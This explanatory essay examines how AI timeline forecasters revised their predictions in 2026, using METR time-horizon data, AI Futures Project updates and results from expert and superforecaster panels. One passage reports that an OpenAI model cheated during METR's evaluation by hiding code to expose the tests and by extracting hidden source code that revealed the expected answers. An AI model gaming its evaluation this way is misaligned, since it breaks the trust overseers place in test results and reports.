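| Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research | Earlier | Most of the evidence concerned coding |
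| Anthropic's Mythos model came three months ahead of the trend | Earlier | Progress then returned to its old rate |
| Longer thinking cost less than he had believed | Earlier | This came from one analysis of one benchmark |
| METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months | None | He had expected this |
| An OpenAI model disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture | Unclear | OpenAI didn't say how much computing power it had spent on such problems |
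| AI remained bad at messy real-world work | Later | Nobody can yet tell whether it is catching up |

The item on thinking time corrected his January argument that longer thinking was making AI too expensive to use. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had since found that as METR's tasks got longer, the cost of having an AI complete one stayed at about 3% of a person's. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks.

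Anthropic's evidence about research was less impressive than it first looked. Mythos would have suggested a better direction 64% of the time when the company's researchers had taken a wrong one, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. AI systems judged which direction was better. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic published its report while preparing to go public, although the company also used the report to urge a pause in AI development.

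Some of the best evidence on messy work came from Andon Labs, which put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also made up a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. These are only two businesses, with no identical ones run by humans for comparison, and many new cafés lose money. The mistakes are still informative, because a competent manager would not make up a floor plan.

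Wiblin moved his AGI date about a year earlier in response to this evidence. In January he had thought it imaginable that AI would fully automate AI research in 2028, and plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July he thought it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. He didn't say how much each piece of evidence contributed. Useful agents, higher revenue and faster research at Anthropic all partly reflect the same improvement in coding, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent reasons would be.

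### Why AGI could still take much longer

Wiblin still thought a slower path, lasting until the mid-2030s, was quite possible, partly because nobody knows which skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without people. Coding skill alone is not enough, but it is unclear whether the AI would also need a star researcher's insight or could make up for mediocre ideas with speed and numbers.

Current models may also lack important abilities that present methods can't easily teach, such as learning from a few examples or having original ideas. Reinforcement learning on coding might eventually improve these abilities too. If it doesn't, companies could build models that are superhuman at programming but mediocre at running a small business.

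Even full automation of AI research might not speed it up much, because researchers would still need chips for their experiments. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks partly to shared code. Despite this very roughly 365-fold gain on those tasks, the pace of progress in the field stayed about constant. By 2030 AI will also be using a large share of the world's new chips, so AI companies won't be able to keep growing by taking chips from other industries.

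### Where they stood in autumn 2026

In July, Wiblin was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics, a judgment that soon looked out of date. By October, Karpathy was saying that mathematicians might need a long time to go through 722 new manuscripts on frontier mathematics. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* describes his post, which also said that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit from AI, while a small group with the best systems was finishing in weeks what might once have taken experts years. On this account, people disagree about AI partly because they are using different systems.

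Access doesn't explain every disagreement. In November, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who are both in FutureSearch's comparison, took part in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50%, and Erdil around 20%, that rapid AI self-improvement would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. If imitation were the main influence on forecasters, a year of dramatic news should have brought their forecasts closer together than this.

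Erdil also made predictions that people can check much sooner. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

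## Forecasters who publish numbers and revise them

Erdil's predictions about video games and laundry will be easy to check because each names a task and a year. A few other forecasters publish numbers for the near future, revise them in public and later compare them with what happened.

Ajeya Cotra, whose Biological Anchors report had put transformative AI around 2050, registered predictions in December 2024 for the end of 2025. In a later review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found she had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark and far too little revenue. She had forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning about $17 billion a year by December 2025, but they were earning about $30.5 billion. Some of the error may have come from her starting figure of $4.5 billion, which she took from a survey. A friend of hers thought the true figure was about $6.4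 billion, and applying her forecast growth rate to that gives $24 billion.

### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon METR would have reported by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. The longest at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her median higher because progress might have sped up recently.

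METR soon estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Cotra's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, March 2026) called her forecast much too conservative. She guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure it.

The table shows the time horizon at the end of 2026 for three doubling times. Seven months was the pace before mid-2024, four months is a common estimate of the recent pace, and 89 days is METR's January 2026 estimate of the pace since 2024.

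| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours in late November 2025 | Starting from 12 hours in early February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours | 35 hours |
| 4 months | 49 hours | 78 hours |
| 89 days | 115 hours | 156 hours |

Cotra's first forecast implies a doubling time of just under six months. To grow from 12 hours to 100 by December, the time horizon would have to double about every three and a half months, so she had raised both the starting point and the growth rate.

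The starting point was very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, those bounds grow to 34 and 429 hours by the end of the year. Uncertainty about this model therefore affects the forecast more than the choice between the three trends.

Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index required less judgment. The top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and she forecast 169. By the summer the AI Futures Project was using a current score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year, which would give about 167 in December. Her revenue forecast of $110 billion may be too low again, since Wiblin reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track to pass $200 billion by the end of the year. That would still be within her range of $60 billion to $300 billion.

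She also listed five things AI probably would be able to do by December and five it probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each. For example, she expected AI to be able to organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, but not a wedding for 100. She made a vague sense of what AI can handle specific enough for other people to check, although she planned to settle unclear cases by asking knowledgeable friends.

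### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Lee explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR needs some tasks a model can do and others it can't to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, METR could say little about the limits of the model's abilities. It had also guessed how long a person would take on many of the longest tasks, instead of timing someone.

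Models may also cheat. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one case, the model hid code in its submissions to expose the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer (METR, 2026). METR could not give a reliable figure for the model's time horizon because the result depended heavily on how it treated these attempts.

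Cotra thinks the measure may stop making sense for very long tasks. Debugging a failing test is a job for one person, because each step depends on the last. A project that would take one person a month, such as building an online shop, is easier to divide, so several people might finish it sooner by each building a part. If every long project were just a collection of shorter ones, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

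METR published results from a harder set of tasks on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

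If a working week is 40 hours, the result is well above Cotra's January median and at the top of her range. But it is far below 100 hours, which would take nearly five more months to reach at the reported pace. So her first forecast may prove more accurate than her correction. This comparison is rough, because METR changed the tasks and the figure is second-hand. A much better model could also still appear before the end of the year.

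Some of the new tasks require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extrapolates the time horizon to predict when AI will run its own research assumes that these abilities will improve too.

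### What changed Greenblatt's mind

The coding agents also surprised Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. In early 2026 he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. By Carlsmith's limit, only news that he had considered no more than 50% likely could justify roughly doubling his estimate.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt writes that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 did so again after he had raised them. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. He expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026, and thought simple changes to how people set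 up agents would make current models considerably more useful.

Greenblatt's biggest earlier mistake was underestimating AI on tasks that require no new ideas and whose results an AI can check easily. He had expected the time horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought it was about 20 times as long. An agent can write its own tests for such tasks and keep working until its program passes them, so most mistakes don't ruin the project.

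We can see the effect by adding checking to the earlier calculation of how often a model finishes a long task. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. Without checking, it would finish a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. If it corrects nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected one, and it finishes 37% of the time.

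Greenblatt also tried this on his own projects. In two large software projects, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor and he sometimes had to tell them to keep going. On a difficult AI research task, they made only about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to just over a week. They were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

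He treats this as evidence against very early dates. He thinks AI has poor judgment in many areas, and that its judgment is improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. Most AI research needs either judgment or expensive experiments, so agents that excel at checkable tasks might speed it up only moderately. His median date for AI contributing more to AI research than people do was early 2031, about a year later than Cotra's.

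He warns that his numbers are unstable. In one week he moved noticeably towards later dates just by thinking more about the question. He still gives precise numbers because he thinks rounding them to the nearest 5% or 10% would make his forecasts slightly worse. He could be right, but a move from 26% to 30% isn't a reliable sign that he has learned something.

### Christiano's comparison with his old forecasts

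Paul Christiano, whose comparison of human and natural designs Cotra used in her report, was working for the US government by 2026. In March, in a personal statement that Wiblin quotes, he wrote that the world was "around the 90th percentile of my AI timelines from 2021". He apparently meant that AI had advanced faster than in about nine-tenths of the futures he had considered. He thought transformative AI arriving within one to four years would be consistent with existing trends.

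A result at the 90th percentile is only a moderate surprise, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see one at least that high a tenth of the time. It should still raise our trust in people who expected faster progress. If another forecaster in 2021 gave progress this fast a 30% chance and Christiano gave it 10%, the result favours the other forecaster by three to one.

Saying that a date is consistent with the trends doesn't give its probability. Christiano was concerned because strong quantitative signs no longer ruled out an early arrival, and Cotra wrote much the same about 2026. But the signs no longer ruled it out partly because METR had run out of hard enough tasks. Without harder tasks, the test results can't show whether AI will arrive soon or take a long time.

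### How Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, updates its forecasts several times a year and explains the changes. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), they moved their medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

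These dates are not entirely comparable with the ones they gave in early 2025, because the earlier dates were for a slightly more demanding milestone and the group later replaced its forecasting model. Lifland's median moved from 2030 to early 2032 even though the new milestone is easier, so his optimism about AI progress fell more during 2025 than the dates suggest.

In the April update, the group added results for three new models, including Opus 4.6, and switched to METR's newer set of tasks. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5, partly because they had reanalysed old results. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

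The update doesn't divide the shift among these causes, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea, assuming an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours in April, a 2,000-hour working year, and a constant doubling time.

| Threshold | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.0 | 5.5 years |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.0 | 4.0 years |
| 1 year | 4 months | 10.4 | 3.5 years |

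The faster doubling accounts for about three-quarters of the change here, and the lower threshold accounts for the rest. The group's own model gives earlier dates because its doublings get faster over time.

Kokotajlo's new threshold is the part most open to doubt, because he based it on an impression. Opus 4.6 led him to move his forecast earlier twice, first by raising the trend and then by lowering the level the trend had to reach. Both changes could be justified, because a model can score well and also provide evidence that a lower score would be enough. But to rule out double counting, a reader would need to know what he had seen the model do that its score didn't already reflect. Lifland moved his date about as far, although the update lists no change to his threshold.

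The group also gave some weight to people at AI companies who still expected automated research sooner than it did, and noted that many other researchers expected it later.

### Forecasting from how much AI speeds up coding

In the summer the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the date, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

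The simplest version assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles at a constant rate. If u is the uplift now, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would give and d is the doubling time in months, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. These imply an Automated Coder in about 21 months, in the spring of 2028. Only the current uplift varies in the table.

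| Current uplift | Where the figure comes from | Wait for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's follow-up trial, new developers | 44 months |
| 1.2 | METR's follow-up trial, returning developers | 33 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | 13 months |

The forecast therefore depends on how much AI speeds up developers' work, which developers in METR's first trial had badly misjudged. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound because the follow-up had probably understated AI's benefit.

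The doubling time has weaker support, mainly two surveys of Anthropic employees. They reported an uplift of 1.25 for a model released in September 2025 and 4 for one from the following spring. That would mean a doubling time of two months, which the group lengthened to 3.5 because the later model was ahead of its trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. But the first survey figure is the median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean, so part of the apparent growth could come from asking different people or averaging their answers differently.

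All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give. The group admits that it may still have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before choosing his inputs. The methods also share a model and assumptions about how computing power will grow, so their agreement is little evidence that those assumptions are right.

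The group also clarified its question, and its forecasts now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Some members had already been assuming this, although the published explanation suggested otherwise. If governments do slow AI down, nobody will be able to score these forecasts directly.

### Grading AI 2027

Some readers began checking AI 2027's forecasts within months of its publication. A commenter in the 2025 discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* noted that one of the scenario's curves put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5, released in August, had reached 25 minutes. The commenter was right to doubt the curve, since METR's best figure was only 3.1 hours in May 2026.

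The group did its own grading in early 2026 and concluded that measured progress was running at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. That figure is an average across categories of prediction. The average across individual predictions was 75%, but almost half of those predictions were about computing power, which the group didn't want to dominate the result.

By the summer, the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's speed. Some of the rise may not reflect faster progress, because the group had dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the comparison. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo calculated that at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. This is earlier than the date the group's model gave in April, so Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier.

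Some of the scenario's other predictions did badly. AI 2027 predicted that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026 and make computing power a high priority, but the group saw no sign of this. It also predicted that the leading company would be secure against major criminal hackers and insiders, but the group thought Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents.

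The biggest numerical error was about how important the public thinks AI is. The survey the group had chosen showed no increase, but the forecasters felt that AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. A reader replied that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, so he trusted the survey more than their impressions. His point is a good one, because forecasters choose a measure in advance mainly to check such impressions.

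### What Kokotajlo expected of 2026

Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. He went through it with the editor Clara Collier in an interview that Collier published as *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

He had predicted that developers would turn programs that predict text into chatbots, get better answers by letting them write notes to themselves, and then combine them into groups that could check one another's work. This is close to what happened with ChatGPT, reasoning models and agents. He also expected a fight over chip exports to China in 2024, but it began in 2022. He predicted that in 2026 AI assistants would be useful but would have no visible effect on economic growth. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly, and by his account the number is now in the billions.

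His worst prediction was about politics. He expected AI propaganda to become so effective that American liberals and conservatives would use separate sets of technology, with one religious coalition building its own internet. He also thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, and he overestimated how quickly companies could build new chip factories. He expected developers to make agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used coding and math problems.

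Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so we can't calculate a Brier score. He also graded the scenario himself in a friendly interview, and a vague prediction is easy to match to something that happened. A detailed story is unlikely to be right in every part, as he says. If it has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

People are also more likely to revisit an old scenario if it turned out well. If fifty people had written one in 2021, the best would probably look impressive even if nobody had much skill. Still, few people in 2021 described the path from chatbots to agents as clearly as he did. He got it right by repeatedly asking what developers could obviously do next with the technology they had.

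When Collier asked how much this record should make her trust AI 2027, he answered that it should increase her trust, but only up to a point. The newer scenario covers less time but more kinds of technical change, including AI that greatly speeds up its own development. Asking what developers could do next worked for changes one or two steps away, but it is less reliable several steps later, when each guess depends on the one before.

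### Ord's case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people pay too much attention to whose median is right. In a 2026 essay he argued that most people should have broad timelines, which give serious weight to a wide range of dates, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, and someone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of the others see things less clearly.

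Even forecasters with early medians spread their probability widely. Ord gives the example of Kokotajlo's forecast for when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 28% chance that it would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later.

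Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His own median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord thinks people who work on AI risk may be neglecting long projects. A book might take five years to have an effect, including the time to write and publish it. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

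One reader agreed with much of this but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He put about 25% on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He thought work aimed at an early arrival does more good because the situation is more dangerous and people can plan for a world much like today's. If an early arrival has a 25% chance and a year's work is worth four times as much in that case, the early case contributes more expected value (0.25 × 4 = 1) than the later one (0.75 × 1 = 0.75), despite being less likely.

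This reply is about what people should work on, and someone could accept it while keeping Ord's probabilities. Ord would accept some of it, since he wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival. The two disagree mainly about how much more valuable early work is, which neither measures.

A broad forecast is less informative than a narrow one, but people can still score it at a fixed date. Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds that the event he was forecasting would happen by the end of 2030, and Ord gave his about 20%. If both were forecasting the same event, Kokotajlo's Brier penalty would be 0.25 whether or not it happened by then, while Ord's would be 0.64 if it happened and 0.04 if it didn't.

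### What readers can learn from a revision

A revised forecast is most informative when it gives a number and a date for a clearly defined event. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but puts the chance of it coming true at only about 6%. It also asks Anthropic for a more precise definition of the event and for intermediate predictions, so that people can judge the forecast before 2027.

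An interval shows how surprised the forecaster should be by the result. Cotra gives a 60% chance that the result will fall between 15 and 40 hours. Forecasters often score such a range by adding its width to a penalty for missing, which for a 60% range is five times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better. If the result is 40 hours, Cotra scores 25, and someone whose 60% range was 10 to 100 hours scores 90. If the result is 60 hours, Cotra scores 25 + 5 × 20 = 125, and the other forecaster still scores 90.

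Cotra's revised forecast of over 100 hours was harder to score than the one it replaced, because it had no upper limit or probability and applied only if METR could measure such lengths.

The stated reason for a revision also matters, because it helps readers separate a change in the evidence from a change in the method. The best way for forecasters to show the difference is to run the old model on the new data, publish the resulting date, and only then change the model. Readers could then see how much of Kokotajlo's revision in April came from METR's results and how much from his opinion of Opus 4.6.

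New data can make a forecaster less certain. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of results should narrow its forecast. The project replied that it should on average, but that the range could widen if progress turned out to be slow, because the remaining probability would spread over many later years.

More data hasn't brought Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts closer together either. They work in the same group and use the same model, but their medians for automated coding were about two years apart at the end of 2025 and again in April. Lifland adds time for unknown problems with the model, because he did this in 2025 and thinks it improved his forecast. He has judged that improvement only against his current beliefs, since nobody has built an Automated Coder yet. When a reader asked which events would settle their disagreement, the group named none and agreed that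 the lack of convergence was somewhat concerning.

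## Panels of experts and superforecasters: how accurate they were and how they moved

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether discussion could bring 169 people to a shared view of the future. The participants had much less in common than Kokotajlo and Lifland, who already agreed about most things when they started forecasting together. The tournament's 172 questions covered subjects including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

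Some participants were experts on one of these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, who had earned the title mainly on short-run questions about geopolitics and economics. The institute's posts differ on how many there were of each. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, as does *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, but other posts reverse the numbers. This hardly matters for AI, because far fewer people answered the AI questions. About 33 superforecasters and 9 AI experts estimated when advanced AI would arrive.

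### Four months of discussion

Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained their reasons and revised both while working in teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and for explanations that helped other people forecast better. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so for distant questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think hard about the question, but it also penalizes them for reporting a view that hardly anyone shares.

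Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that discussion did not lead the experts and superforecasters to the same answers. The organisers had hoped it would, since the experts knew the subjects and the superforecasters knew how to forecast. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither group materially changed the other's views.

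The two groups disagreed most about AI. For one question, they forecast when a single system could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert said 2046. Teams with earlier forecasts pointed to recent progress and scaling laws. Others replied that those teams gave too much weight to the last few years, and that AI might need new breakthroughs.

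Discussion had opposite effects within the two groups. According to Hadshar, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have learned from one another or simply conformed. There were only nine AI experts, so one or two changing their minds could explain the increase.

A follow-up survey suggests that many participants had no settled view. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Their median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some of them gave inconsistent answers. Despite their proven skill with probabilities, they probably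 worked out a new answer each time someone asked, and the wording influenced what came to mind.

### How the AI forecasts turned out

The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to what happened.

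Three of the questions were about benchmarks. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
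|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups had given each of the four results less than a 50% chance. If the results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' forecasts about a 1 in 32,000 chance.

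The four results weren't independent, because better language models raised all of them. The chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. It is therefore just about possible that the experts were unlucky, but harder to believe that the superforecasters were.

Multiplying the ratios in the last column for the four results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts over the superforecasters. If we count the four results as a single test, the odds are only about 3 to 1. Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should now trust the experts more about AI, but probably by closer to 3 to 1 than 65 to 1.

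Indirect evidence also suggests that the superforecasters expected too little progress. Hadshar reports that the institute put some of their forecasts into Cotra's Biological Anchors model, leaving her estimate of the computation needed unchanged. The median date for transformative AI moved to about 2080, nearly 30 years later than with her own inputs. The superforecasters must therefore have expected slower growth than Cotra did in the amount of computation developers could afford for training. Her assumptions about that growth have turned out to be too low.

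### Why the two groups were equally accurate overall

Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

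The experts' advantage on AI didn't carry over to climate technology. Here both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual figure | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

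In both subjects, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Experts may know more about their own technology, but they may also be more hopeful about it, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the AI results alone. Different experts forecast each subject, so one group's success with AI is little evidence about the other group's judgment.

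Individually, neither experts nor superforecasters beat two simple formulas, one that kept values unchanged and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

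### Whether habits from geopolitics explain the gap

Superforecasters learned their skill on questions such as whether a government will fall by June. Usually it doesn't, and people who follow the news closely tend to overestimate how often things change. A forecaster who has learned this starts from how often similar events have happened and distrusts dramatic stories. A forecaster who applied the same habit to language models in 2022 would have underestimated their progress.

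The objection that optimistic teams gave too much weight to recent progress sounds like an example of this habit. Good forecasters routinely make this objection, and they are usually right to. They would have been rewarded for it on these 38 questions, where the no-change formula did well. But the recent past was the best guide to AI, because progress in the previous few years was much faster than the average since the 1950s.

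This explanation is incomplete, though. The experts had no special training in geopolitical forecasting, yet they gave AI only an 8.6% chance of winning an olympiad gold medal. The superforecasters also don't always expect little change, since they predicted over 30 times as much carbon capture as took place. The superforecasters' habits may explain some of the gap between them and the experts, but something else must explain why both groups underestimated AI progress. Possible causes include exponential growth bias and unfamiliarity with language models.

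Hadshar had already warned of how little evidence there was that superforecasters' accuracy extended to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. A better test of the habit would compare superforecasters who had followed AI closely with others who hadn't. If both groups had been equally pessimistic, a general habit would be the likelier cause.

### A panel that answers every month

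The tournament collected its forecasts once. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for new forecasts every month. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. The panel is due to run until 2028, so its members should eventually have a track record on dozens of questions about AI.

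The panel's median forecasts don't show how widely the experts disagreed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A quarter of the experts thought AI-discovered drugs would make up at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter said 10% or less.

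People's professions explain little of this. In the first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between types of expert and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%, when chance would produce about 5%. Economists on the panel were not systematically more sceptical than people who work in the AI industry. In the old collections of public predictions, by contrast, people working on AGI expected it much sooner than others did. One possible reason is that the institute chose whom to ask, whereas those collections included only people who had decided to make a prediction publicly.

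The panel's first checkable forecasts about AI have mostly been too low. In the fourth survey wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

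The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the test set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant five correct answers. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 had therefore added only two to the problems that AI systems had already solved.

The forecast was still far too low, because the question was about the best score, which was at least 33%. But that score is weaker evidence of AI's ability than it appears. The model solved five of 15 problems, so its true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. When many models take a short test, one is also likely to do well partly by luck, and a careful forecaster would have allowed for that.

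### What changed in nine months

In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel again answered one question from the first wave, about AI's impact on society by 2040. The question used a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity is at level 8 (technology of the century), and agriculture is at level 9 (technology of the millennium).

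| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. One point is a wide margin on this scale, because someone who moved by 0.9, more than twice the superforecasters' average change, would still be counted among the 74%.

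The 11% are interesting because good coding agents arrived between the two surveys, and most well-known forecasters who revised their dates in early 2026 moved them earlier. Some panelists may have had good reasons to move their dates later, such as AI's poor results at messy work. Others may have forgotten their first answer and made up a new one. If many people's answers shift by a point at random, the group's average is more meaningful than any one person's change. The institute could measure this noise by asking some panelists the same question twice within a week.

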